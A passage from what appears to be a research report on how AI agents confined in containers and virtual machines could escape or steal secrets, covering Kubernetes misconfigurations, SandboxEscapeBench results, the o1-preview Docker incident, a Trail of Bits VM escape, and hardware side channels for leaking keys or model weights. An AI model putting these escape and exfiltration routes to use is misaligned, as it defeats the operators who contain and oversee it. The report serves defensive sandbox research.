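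The fix is to forbid privileged containers and these mounts for any pod that runs an agent, but people often don't do this because it is inconvenient. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions.

The last group consists of internal stores, such as OpenAI's package mirror, which supply containers with software packages, container images and files. If all the containers share one credential with write access, any agent can change what the others read. An operator can reduce the risk by giving each workload its own read-only credential and a network policy that lets it connect only to the stores it needs. The agent can still attack those stores, because it must be able to send them requests.

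### One cluster seen from two places

Suppose a small company runs its online shop on a Kubernetes cluster rented from a cloud provider, then gives a coding agent a pod in the same cluster. In the careless version of this setup, the engineer worked in a hurry, and in the careful version the engineer closed each of the interfaces above.

| | Internet, careless | Agent's pod, careless | Internet, careful | Agent's pod, careful |
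|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop website** | Open | Open | Open | Blocked |
| **API server** | Answers, but requires a credential | Accepts the pod's credential, which may create pods | Unreachable | Blocked, and the pod has no credential |
| **Metadata service** | Reachable only through a flaw in the shop | Supplies the machine's cloud credentials | Unreachable | Blocked |
| **Host resources** | Unreachable | A host folder that the agent can write to | Unreachable | None |
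| **Package store** | Unreachable | Read and write, with a shared credential | Unreachable | Read only, with its own credential |
| **Kernel that handles the pod's requests** | Unreachable | The host's | Unreachable | gVisor's |

In the careless cluster, the outsider still needs a flaw in the shop or a stolen credential. The agent has three ways to gain control of more of the system, none of which requires a software flaw. Careful configuration hides the API server from the outsider but changes little else that the outsider sees. The agent loses much more, but it can still send requests to the package store and to gVisor's kernel, neither of which the outsider can reach.

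The engineer can use published rules for some of these settings. Kubernetes (2026) has introduced a project called Agent Sandbox because agents don't fit its existing types of workload well. Agents run untrusted code, need to keep their identity and files, and sit idle most of the time. The project's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* makes a cluster reject any agent sandbox with unsafe settings. A sandbox must use gVisor and may not run as root, run in privileged mode, hold a service account credential or mount a host folder. The rules cover every container in the pod, including those that run only briefly at the start, where someone could otherwise hide an unsafe setting.

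According to the policy's description, keeping a sandbox off the host's own network effectively blocks the metadata service. That may be true on some clouds, but SUSE describes ordinary pods reaching the service by default on several clouds, so an operator should also block it with a network policy. Newer releases of Agent Sandbox apply such a policy by default to sandboxes that operators create from its templates. These releases also block internal addresses unless the operator lists exceptions.

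These rules apply only to agent sandboxes. If the engineer doesn't also restrict the shop's own pod, it may still have a credential and access to the metadata service. An outsider who breaks into the shop would then have more access than the agent.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and AISI, used their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, to measure how well models exploit openings like these. Its 18 tasks cover three layers. Four tasks involve orchestration flaws, such as a service account with too many permissions. Eight involve the runtime and its settings, including privileged containers and exposed control sockets, and six involve the kernel.

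Eight of the 18 tasks contain only a misconfiguration. The other ten depend on a publicly known software flaw that the researchers deliberately left in place. Security experts rated the tasks from level 1, which should take a professional less than ten minutes, to level 5, which should take one to two hours.

To win, an agent had to retrieve a piece of text from the virtual machine hosting its container. It knew it had to escape but not which weakness to use, and it faced no defenders. Hardware side channels, attacks on the hypervisor and attempts to persuade people were out of scope. The results therefore show how well a model can exploit an existing weakness, but not how often real containers have one or whether a security team would stop the attack.

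The researchers planned five runs of every task for each model. This table shows the share of runs that some of the models won.

| Model | Token limit | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Misconfigurations | Known flaws | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 0% | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 41% | 0% | 14% | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 | 52% |
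| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 69% | 0% | 33% | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 66% | 0% | 47% | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 | 64% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 86% | 30% | 87% | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 | 84% |

All five models succeeded in every run at level 1, and all except GPT-5.5 did so at level 2. The paper's main text gives GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a success rate of 40% at level 3 and zero at levels 4 and 5. The detailed results match this, except that they show Opus succeeding in two of its five runs on one level 5 task. According to the paper, Opus solved that task through a simpler flaw than the intended one, which may be why the main text doesn't count those two runs as successes.

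The paper also gives two overall success rates for Opus 4.5, 49% in the text and 52% in the detailed results. Opus succeeded in 44 runs, which is 49% of the 90 runs the researchers planned and 52% of the 84 in the results. It solved 10 of the 18 tasks (56%) at least once.

Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It had 40 times as many tokens as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and Marchand and colleagues found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so some of its lead over those two models probably comes from the larger budget. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had the same budget as Mythos Preview and succeeded in none of their level 4 runs, so the budget can't explain all of its lead.

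A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability. GPT-5.2 won only 27% of its runs, well below the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, it gave up before reaching its token limit, sometimes refusing to continue and sometimes declaring the task impossible.

### Hints, unplanned escapes and crashes

In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which kind of weakness the container had. Opus's success rate on the hard tasks doubled, and it needed far fewer tokens. GPT-5's final results hardly changed. With limits below about 100,000 tokens, the hint greatly improved both models' results, which suggests that much of their early work is finding the weakness.

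An agent with employee-like access could find similar hints in a company's internal documents or in a note from an earlier agent. The GPT-5 result is a reason not to assume that such hints always help. Marchand and colleagues speculate that GPT-5 learned useful things about its environment by exploring without a hint, and that a hint may have narrowed its search too soon.

While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models also escaped in four unplanned ways. Two used the virtual machine's remote login, which the container could reach over the internal network. The virtualisation software came with a default password and a publicly known key, and the researchers hadn't replaced them. In the other two, a model exploited an easier flaw than the intended one in the same outdated kernel. The researchers closed each route when they found it. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*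 acknowledges that even security-conscious teams can easily leave such gaps.

Many of the later models' failed runs ended because the agent broke its own environment. Marchand and colleagues counted 75 such failures in the runs with the larger token limit. In 18 of them, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on the kernel. In the rest, the agent damaged something closer to itself, such as its shell or pod. Breakages of both kinds account for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. GPT-5.5's typically came about 5% of the way through the run.

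Mythos Preview might have succeeded in more runs if its environment hadn't crashed, so 84% may understate what it can do. But on a real system, crashing the host would likely attract attention. An agent that had to avoid crashes might have to give up its riskier kernel attacks, and SandboxEscapeBench doesn't measure how well it would do without them.

Every successful escape relied on a weakness that was already public. Marchand and colleagues concluded from the original results that correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes were still appropriate for the models of the time. The benchmark is weak evidence for this, because each task contained a known weakness and the models had little reason to search for a new one. They also advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default, which is the safer conclusion.

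### An exposed Docker interface in 2024

A model had exploited a misconfiguration like this in 2024, when OpenAI tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a secret text from a container. The container failed to start. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), the model scanned the network, found the Docker service that controlled the test containers and used it to start the container. Marchand and colleagues add that the model read protected files this way.

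OpenAI had left the Docker interface exposed by mistake, so the model didn't need to exploit a software flaw. It apparently couldn't have got much further, because the tests ran on an isolated network. At the time, this was a striking example of a model going outside its assigned task in order to complete it. In SandboxEscapeBench, exploiting a similar opening is one of the easiest tasks. Of the 13 models in the detailed results, only the small GPT-5 nano failed to exploit it in every run.

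### Position and misconfiguration

Most of the openings in this section require both an inside position and a mistake by the operator. An outsider can't use a powerful credential in a pod without first getting into the pod, and an agent in a carefully configured pod won't find one. Giving each factor a fixed share of the agent's advantage therefore makes little sense, but one can ask how much of the advantage would remain if operators corrected their mistakes.

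With correct settings, the models of late 2025 would keep very little of this advantage. GPT-5 succeeded in 98% of its runs against misconfigurations but only 10% against known flaws, so correct settings would have stopped most of its escapes even on outdated software. Mythos Preview succeeded in 98% and 74%, so an operator running a model like that also has to install security updates promptly. The operator controls updates too, so this part of the advantage also comes as much from poor maintenance as from the agent's position.

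Even operators who know the risks keep making these mistakes. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, across six test runs, in which Claude models reached the public internet and compromised real targets. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but mistakes in the network configuration had left a route to the internet open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. An outside attacker would have gained nothing from those mistakes because he already has internet access.

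Even when a system is well configured and promptly updated, the agent can still attack the services it needs for its work through flaws that nobody has fixed yet. This part of its advantage over an outside attacker comes only from its position inside the system. Settings can narrow it but can't remove it while the agent still needs those services. The incident with OpenAI's package service shows that this access can be enough for an escape, but neither that incident nor SandboxEscapeBench shows how often it would be enough.

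The small company's cluster, built in both versions, would suit a controlled comparison. Many of the original SandboxEscapeBench runs cost about a dollar, so a few hundred attempts from each position might be affordable.

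## What the agent knows: source code from training and live reconnaissance

An agent that can send requests to a package store or a sandbox's kernel still has to find a flaw there. Three kinds of knowledge help. The first is the *public source code and documentation* of widely used software such as Linux and Kubernetes. The second is the target's *configuration*, meaning which versions it runs, which options its operators chose and how its parts connect. The third is *recent flaws and fixes*, including fixes the operators haven't installed yet.

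| | Agent without internet access | Agent with internet access | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public code and documentation** | What the model remembers from training, plus any copies within reach | Current versions | Current versions |
| **Configuration** | Reads its own environment directly; infers the rest | The same | Scans, guesses or buys the information |
| **Recent flaws and fixes** | Those published before its training ended; newer ones only if an internal service supplies them | Everything public | Everything public |

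The agent has a clear advantage only in knowing how the system is configured. Anyone can download the source code of Kubernetes, and an outsider who uses an AI model can also draw on whatever the model retained from training. Training mainly helps an agent that has no internet connection, because it partly makes up for being unable to download the code.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". If a key leaks, its owner can replace it quickly, but replacing the design of a system that thousands of people use may take years.

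By the same reasoning, a sandbox shouldn't depend on the agent never having read the sandbox's manual. It should hold because the agent lacks a credential or because the code has no flaw that the agent can use. A company shouldn't rely on keeping its network configuration secret either, but an outsider who doesn't know the layout loses time and may set off alarms while exploring. An agent already inside can skip some of that work, and its operator may also have given it a credential.

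Public code helps defenders too, because anyone can look for flaws and report them. But this only works if someone looks carefully enough to find a flaw and users install the fix. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, that let anyone on the internet take full control of some servers. The flaw had been in the public code for 17 years. Publishing a fix also helps both sides, because the patch, which Anthropic calls "a roadmap to the bug", shows attackers where to look on machines that haven't installed it.

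### What models remember of public code

Models don't keep a searchable copy of the public code they train on. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that code models reproduce. The researchers had 13 models write 186 complete programs from specifications of real public projects, with the network switched off. They then checked what share of the twelve-token sequences in each model's code also appeared in the original project.

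Claude Fable 5's code overlapped with the original by more than half in 30 of the 186 tasks, and by 98% in one. GPT-5.6 Sol's overlap never reached 15%, yet it completed 61% of the tasks, close to Fable 5's 65%. Fable 5 also did no better on the tasks where it reproduced the most code. Evidently, a model could write a working program without having memorized the original. But nobody prompted the models to reproduce the originals, so they may have memorized more than this test showed.

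*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more direct test of what models remember. The researchers took known bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and gave each model an identifier and a small part of each bug's description, but no access to the project's files. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the bugs before, and recalled details of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%.

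Models have probably seen the bugs in SWE-bench Verified discussed much more often than ordinary ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews a study in which models had to name the faulty file from a bug's description alone. Their accuracy reached 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 53% on other projects.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models for memorisation, using tasks that included security flaws. They changed each input slightly and checked whether performance dropped sharply, as it tends to when a model has memorised the answer. The models' sensitivity scores stayed below 0.1 on a collection of patched vulnerabilities, compared with up to 0.8 on one programming benchmark. This suggests that the models weren't relying on memorised fixes, but they are much weaker than the models that now find serious flaws.

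None of these tests measures how well models recall the software that confines agents. Models may remember the Linux kernel or Kubernetes better than the projects Ding and colleagues used, because people have written far more about those two. But the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, while half of the projects in the study had fewer than about 7,400, and a model that remembers parts of the kernel may not remember the part with the flaw.

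An agent can benefit without remembering any code exactly. If it knows where Kubernetes normally puts a pod's credential, it can look there first.

### Finding flaws without the source code

A compiler turns a program's source code into a *binary*, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run. Compiling discards the programmers' comments and often most of the names they chose, so a binary is much harder to understand than the source code. Companies that sell closed-source software usually publish only the binary.

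AI models have made missing source code less of an obstacle. Anthropic had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from binaries, search it for flaws and check the results against the original files. Working offline, the model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

The most thorough measurements come from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They gave agents twelve parts of the Windows kernel, a debugger and a *disassembler*, which translates machine instructions into a more readable form. The agents had no source code, no internet access and no hint about where to look. Across all the experiments, the agents found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later.

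The researchers then made the binaries harder to read for GPT-6 Sol, the model that had found the most flaws. It found 37% fewer without *symbols*, the names that the developers had given to functions and data, and 67% fewer without the disassembler. The researchers ran each condition only once on the twelve targets, so the percentages are rough, but making a program readable clearly helps an agent a lot. Full source code would probably help even more, though Kim and colleagues didn't have any to test this with.

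The researchers checked whether the models were simply remembering fixes. Of the 248 findings in the main comparison, at most 27 (11%) could have come from an update that was public before the model's training ended. The researchers also looked at 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. If remembering fixes helped, each model should have been less likely to find flaws fixed after its cutoff date. The odds ratio for later against earlier fixes was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.83), where 1 would mean no difference. The models may have gained nothing from remembering fixes, or their odds may have been about twice as good for flaws they could have read about.

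These results show that an agent can find flaws in a program without having its source code, but they don't show how much training on that code would have helped. A developer could measure that directly by training the same model twice, once with the code and once without it. None of the studies here did this or isolated the effect of training in any other way.

### Reading the configuration

Many weaknesses don't appear in a program's source code. Ziegler (2026) points out in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that they can come from settings, from how a company deploys a program, or from combining parts that are safe on their own.

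Ziegler's company, XBOW, used Mythos Preview to look for known flaws in open-source web applications. It compared runs with access to the live site, the source code or both, and having both worked best. Every flaw in the set was visible in the code, but taking away the live site still hurt performance more than taking away the code. This result suits XBOW, which sells tests of live sites, but it makes sense that an attacker benefits from trying its ideas on the real system. The comparison may also understate the value of source code, since the model could have seen these applications' code in training.

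An outsider can test a public website as easily as an inside agent can, but the agent can also examine the system from within. It can use ordinary commands to find its kernel version, list the folders its container can use and look for other services on the internal network. It can then check its guesses against those services.

A virtual machine limits what the agent can learn about the host as well as what it can reach. An agent in an ordinary container sees the version of the host's kernel, while one in a virtual machine sees the version of its own kernel and has to infer the host's, for example from how the simulated hardware behaves.

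Outsiders can sometimes get configuration details just by querying a system. To attack the FreeBSD server, Mythos Preview needed two facts about that particular machine. The model found that if the server also ran a newer version of the same service, anyone could query it and get enough information to work out both.

### Recent flaws and fixes

An agent that can't go online won't have learned about the latest flaws from training. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives June 2026 as the latest training cutoff that any developer had stated, for Anthropic's then-current models and Grok 4.7. In December 2026, an offline agent running on one of them wouldn't know about the last six months or so of fixes. A package mirror could fill some of this gap if it holds a newer version of a program than the target runs, because the agent can compare the two and see what the developers changed.

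*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can use such a comparison. The study used 100 flaws in open-source projects, with each program compiled before and after the fix. The agents received both binaries but no source code or description of the flaw. They could download packages from official Linux repositories but couldn't search the web. GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88% of the tasks, and in 20% it broke into a test server running the old version.

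In a smaller experiment on 20 of these tasks, the researchers withheld the fixed binary. Without it, GPT-5.6 broke in twice and triggered 55% of the flaws, compared with five break-ins and 90% of the flaws when it had both binaries. These numbers are small, but the agents' records from the main experiment support the result. In 17 of the 26 break-ins by all models, the agent found the flaw it used by comparing the two binaries.

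A written description of the flaw was less useful than a patched binary. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6's break-in rate was 24% without a description and 20% with one. Hints had similarly mixed effects in the container experiments by Marchand and colleagues. A patched binary may help more because the agent can also test its attack on it, and an attack that crashes only the unpatched version probably triggers the right flaw.

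### The Trail of Bits experiment

In August 2026, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits tested whether GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, could escape from the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox. To succeed, the agent had to read a file outside the virtual machine. The host was a development computer running Debian 12, an older version of that Linux distribution. It ran the virtual machine with KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, and QEMU, which simulates hardware such as disks and network cards. This setup was fairly ordinary, since Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes QEMU as part of most Linux virtualisation systems.

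Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports three rounds, with the engineer updating the software after each of the first two:

- **A recently disclosed flaw.** Within about an hour, the agent had built an attack on a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. No public attack code existed for it. The attempt froze the host before the agent could read the file. The engineer still counted it as an escape, and was confident that the agent would have succeeded with more work.
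- **Fixes that hadn't reached the distribution.** The engineer installed the latest kernel that Debian 12 offered. The agent then escaped through two flaws in the library that provided the virtual machine's network connection. The library's developers had fixed both, but Debian 12 still supplied the old version. They hadn't labelled one of the fixes as a security fix.
- **Zero-days.** The engineer rebuilt QEMU and the library from the newest source code and left out features that the virtual machine didn't need. The agent escaped again by combining four flaws, three of which were zero-days when it found them.

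The agent worked mostly on its own for about 12 hours and abandoned several approaches. It tried to attack a printing service on the host, but an access restriction stopped it. It also discovered that the engineer had switched off the usual protections against hardware flaws, and tried to read the host's memory through those flaws, but this was too unreliable. It then searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries.

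The final escape still depended partly on outdated software. Kernel developers had already fixed the fourth flaw, but nobody had recognised it as a security problem, so the fix hadn't reached Debian's kernel. With a fully current kernel, the agent would have needed another route, which it might well have found, given how many flaws it discovered.

The engineer also ran the agent against Firecracker, which has much less code to attack than QEMU. The agent froze the host again, using kernel flaws already fixed in newer versions, but it couldn't escape. Trail of Bits thinks it might have succeeded with more time. Anthropic had a similar result with Mythos Preview, which found a memory flaw in a different virtual machine program, one written mostly in a memory-safe language. The flaw could crash the host, but the model couldn't turn it into an escape.

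### What the experiment combined

The agent could run anything it liked in the virtual machine, so it could send requests to QEMU and KVM that an outside attacker couldn't. Like an outside attacker, it could also download current source code and research papers, which many confined agents can't.

Internet access probably helped in every round. A flaw disclosed only a few weeks earlier was probably too recent to be in the model's training data. In the last round, the engineer had just built QEMU from the newest source code, and an offline agent would have had to rely on what it had learned about older versions in training. It couldn't have analysed the new QEMU binary the way the agents analysed Windows, because that binary is on the host, outside the virtual machine.

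The engineer also started the agent on the host and gave it a remote login to the virtual machine, because escape attempts were likely to crash the virtual machine. From there, the agent may have been able to look up the host's software versions and settings. The engineer could check the final attack for cheating, but the check wouldn't necessarily reveal whether the agent had used this information to choose its targets. Trail of Bits doesn't explain how the agent learned that the hardware protections were off.

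The result still matters for anyone who gives an agent a virtual machine and an internet connection, as many developers do. It is much weaker evidence about an agent with no connection, or about an outsider who doesn't yet have an account on the machine.

### A test that would separate the factors

To separate these factors, researchers could keep the model, the target and the token limit the same and vary four things:

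- **Current information.** The agent gets no connection, a package mirror or the whole internet.
- **Configuration.** The agent either receives an exact list of the host's versions and settings or has to work them out.
- **Familiarity.** The target runs either the public code or a version that does the same thing but looks different. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest disguising programs in this way to see how much agents rely on memory. They warn that it also makes programs harder to analyse, so the researchers would need to disguise some code that the model can't have seen and measure that effect separately.
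- **Starting position.** The agent starts either inside the target or on the internet. The small company's cluster would suit this comparison better than a virtual machine, which an outsider can barely reach.

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to vary an attacker's knowledge separately from its position. The paper's system could read all of a target's source code but had to attack through the interface a real attacker would have. It exploited 59% of 72 known flaws in open-source AI agent software. Adding runs without the source code would show how much that knowledge helps an outsider.

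With two settings for each factor, the test would have 16 combinations. Ten attempts at each would cost about $50,000 if each attempt cost roughly $310, the average for a run in Kim and colleagues' main comparison. An AI developer or a government institute could afford that. If agents escaped nearly as often with no network connection and no list of versions, operators would gain little by cutting off the network or hiding the configuration, and would have to rely on stronger sandboxes.

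## Shared hardware and side channels

Even a carefully configured sandbox usually runs on a machine that other programs use. An agent inside it may have no credentials for those programs and no network route to them, but it can still affect them or learn about them through the hardware they share. An attacker on the internet normally shares no hardware with the target, so to do the same he first has to rent space on the same machine or break into something already running there.

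### How programs on one machine affect each other

Reading main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in smaller, faster memories called *caches*. Programs on the same processor often share a cache, and when one program fills it, it pushes out another's data. By timing its own reads, a program can work out which parts of the cache the other program has been using. This can reveal a secret, because the memory locations a program reads often depend on the data it is handling. Lampson's covert channel, which used changes in a machine's speed, worked on the same principle, except that the program leaked the data on purpose.

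When a program's next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived from memory yet, the processor predicts the step from a record of earlier ones and starts on it. The part that makes these predictions is the *branch predictor*. Programs may share it too, so one program can influence its predictions for another.

Main memory holds bits as electrical charge in tightly packed rows. If a program reads the same rows often enough, charge can leak from neighboring rows until some bits change value. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, alters data instead of revealing it, so it isn't a side channel, but it also requires the attacker to run code on the right machine. Accelerators such as graphics processors have their own caches and memory, with similar problems.

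### Renting a place beside the target

Cloud companies save money by running several customers' virtual machines on one server. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) investigated whether an attacker could get a virtual machine onto the same server as a chosen target's in Amazon's cloud.

The researchers began by renting virtual machines of every size in every zone of Amazon's US region. The internal network addresses followed a regular pattern, which let them estimate where a public website was running and what size of machine it used. They also found a quick network test for whether two virtual machines were on the same server. To check the test, they had one of their own machines send short messages to another by keeping a disk busy, which should work only if both machines used that disk. Of 62 messages between pairs that had passed the network test,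 60 arrived intact and two each had one wrong bit.

The researchers then tried two ways of getting onto the same physical machine as a target. In one, they started 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days and checked whether each shared hardware with any of 1,686 public web servers. They reached 141 of these servers, or 8.4%. The first 510 virtual machines were enough to reach 90% of the 141, so starting more added little.

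The other approach worked much better against a single target. Amazon tended to place newly started machines on the same few servers, so the researchers started a target of their own and, within five minutes, 20 more machines from another account. At least one of the 20 ran on the same server as the target in 12 of 30 attempts (40%). At the time, 20 small machines cost $2 an hour. In a separate experiment, the success rate was no lower two days after the targets had started.

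Once the researchers shared a server with a target, they learned fairly little. They could tell how busy the target was and estimate how much web traffic it received. On a laboratory machine set up like Amazon's, they could also time another user's keystrokes to within about 13 milliseconds, which can help an attacker guess a password. They didn't extract any cryptographic keys. They recommended letting customers pay for a server that no stranger could share, because they doubted that anyone could find and block every side channel.

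Amazon's placement rules have presumably changed since 2009, so the percentages are out of date. But the study showed that an outsider could buy an insider's position for a few dollars, at least on hardware that anyone can rent. An AI developer doesn't sell space on its private cluster, so an outsider has to break in, while an agent working there already has a place. If the agent is allowed to create pods, it may also be able to request a particular machine through Kubernetes.

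### The same flaw from inside and outside

Spectre, a family of processor flaws made public in January 2018, allows a direct comparison between an agent inside a system and an attacker outside it. In one version, the attacker sends a program a series of valid requests, then asks for data outside the permitted range. Because the earlier requests passed the program's safety check, the processor's branch predictor predicts that this one will too, and the processor reads the data before the check is complete. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed the cache. The attacker can then recover the data by timing later operations that depend on the cache.

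Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, reported that their unoptimised demonstration read about 10 kilobytes a second on a tablet computer.

Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues (2018) showed in *NetSpectre* that a machine can leak data to an attacker whose code it never runs. Processor makers had thought such machines were safe. The attacker only sends requests over a network and times the replies. Ordinary variation in network delay was hundreds of times larger than the timing difference they were looking for, so they repeated the measurement a million times for each bit. This gave about 15 bits an hour over a wired local network. A different method, which detects whether the processor has recently switched on a unit that it powers down when idle, reached 60 bits an hour. Between two virtual machines in Google's cloud, they needed 20 million measurements per bit and got about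 3 bits an hour.

The table shows how long each attack would take to read a 256-bit encryption key and to read a terabyte of weights, roughly the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | Code on the same machine | 10 kilobytes a second | 3 milliseconds | 3 years |
| NetSpectre, through the cache | Same local network | 15 bits an hour | 17 hours | 61 million years |
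| NetSpectre, faster method | Same local network | 60 bits an hour | 4 hours | 15 million years |
| NetSpectre, faster method | Another virtual machine in the same cloud region | 3 bits an hour | 3.5 days | 300 million years |

By these figures, the attacker on the machine is about 19 million times as fast as the one using the cache over a network. The real gap is probably smaller, because the 10-kilobyte demonstration had the attacker and the victim in a single program, so the attack didn't have to cross a boundary between two customers. Kocher and colleagues also read the memory of a separate program, but gave no speed for that. NetSpectre's figures also come from favourable conditions. Schwarz and colleagues wrote the victim program and included the vulnerable patterns of code, whereas an attack on a real server would need such patterns to exist in the parts that handle network requests.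 The attacker was also close to the target, and delays over the wider internet vary more.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows where the secret is, reads it without errors and keeps going at a steady rate. None of this is likely over three years, during which the developer would probably replace the model. Weights are usually in an accelerator's memory, which this attack doesn't read. A thousand agents, each sharing hardware with a separate copy of the weights, could in principle divide the work and finish in just over a day if each matched the demonstration's speed.

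Keys are therefore a much more realistic target than weights. A stolen key might open the storage that holds the weights, and the thief could then copy them over an ordinary connection, subject to any limit on outgoing data. Seventeen hours is also a short time for an outsider, since the median intrusion in Mandiant's data lasts 14 days. Schwarz and colleagues note that a defender could detect the flood of identical requests or add random delays to replies. An attacker can send requests more slowly to avoid notice, but each bit takes longer.

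NetSpectre could also locate a program's code in memory in about two hours. Operating systems randomise this location to make remote attacks harder. Someone who can already run code on the machine can easily get around this protection, so the result matters mainly to outsiders.

### Leaks from virtual machines

Processor and software makers have added many protections against Spectre since 2018, but gaps remain. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) reports one in the protections between virtual machines and their hosts. A customer who controls a virtual machine can influence the processor's guesses while it runs QEMU, the program that simulates the machine's hardware, and so read QEMU's memory. According to SecurityWeek's article *VMScape*, the attack works on all of AMD's Zen processors and on older Intel processors.

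The attack read 32 bytes a second. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key should take one second, and reading a terabyte would take about a thousand years. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that extracting a disk-encryption key took about 18 minutes. Much of that time was probably spent finding the key.

To exploit VMSCAPE, an attacker has to be inside a virtual machine on the host, which is where a company might put an agent it doesn't trust. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) explains that the Linux fixes apply existing protections to programs like QEMU. An operator who installs the fixes can keep using shared servers, though researchers may well find another flaw.

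### Attacks on graphics processors

Some graphics processors have leaked data much faster. They keep working data in small, fast memories, which on some models weren't cleared between programs. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, wrote a program that collected the data left by the previous program. While another user chatted with a small language model on the same AMD card, the program collected about 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct the model's replies with high accuracy. Putting the two users in separate containers didn't prevent the leak.

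The attacker needed only an ordinary user's right to run programs on the card. But the victim had to be using a model that the attacker could download, because the weights in the model's last layer were too large to steal in full this way. The flaw leaked data far faster than Spectre, so some hardware flaws might let an attacker steal a terabyte in less than three years.

LeftoverLocals affected some devices from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA said its cards, which most AI companies use, weren't affected. By February 2024, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had fixed some or all of their affected products, while AMD was still considering what to do. Programmers could also have their software clear the memory before finishing, but this is hard to check because most graphics code is inside libraries.

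Rowhammer affects some NVIDIA cards. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight bit flips in the memory of an A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Flipping one bit in the weights of an image-recognition model reduced its accuracy by 56% to 80%, depending on the model. The attacker had to share the card with the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. NVIDIA advised customers to switch error correction on.

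A follow-up, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), defeated this defence. The error correction can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block of memory and detect two, but it can miss three. *GPUThor* found a much more intense way to access the memory. With error correction off, it caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with about 16 for the earlier attack. With error correction on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour, and recovering from each crash can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud.

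More seriously, an ordinary program on the A6000 gained root on the host computer while error correction was on. The attack took less than two minutes, after four days of preparation on that particular card. In this test, the attacker had the card to itself, so giving each customer a separate card wouldn't have prevented the attack. An agent that trains models in a container on such a card would start from much the same position, which supports Babcock and colleagues' 2017 worry about graphics processors.

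But the attack caused no bit flips on the newer workstation cards that the researchers tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA's A100 and H100 server accelerators use. The attack is therefore weak evidence about the machines that run the largest models. The researchers recommend stronger error correction and memory that detects repeated access to the same rows and protects against it. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026 and that the exploit code was due for release on 15 November. With published code, an agent or a human attacker would need less expertise to try the attack.

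### What an outsider can learn from encrypted traffic

An outsider is better placed than an agent to use one kind of side channel, the patterns in encrypted network traffic. Most chatbots send replies a few characters at a time, in encrypted packets. Encryption hides the words but not the packets' sizes or timing. Anyone who carries or watches the traffic, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can record both. An agent in a container usually can't see other users' connections.

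McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested what such an observer could learn about conversations with 28 language models. They asked each model about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. On a standard score where 100% is perfect, the best classifier scored above 98% for most models. Scores for Google's and Amazon's models were lower, between 71% and 84%.

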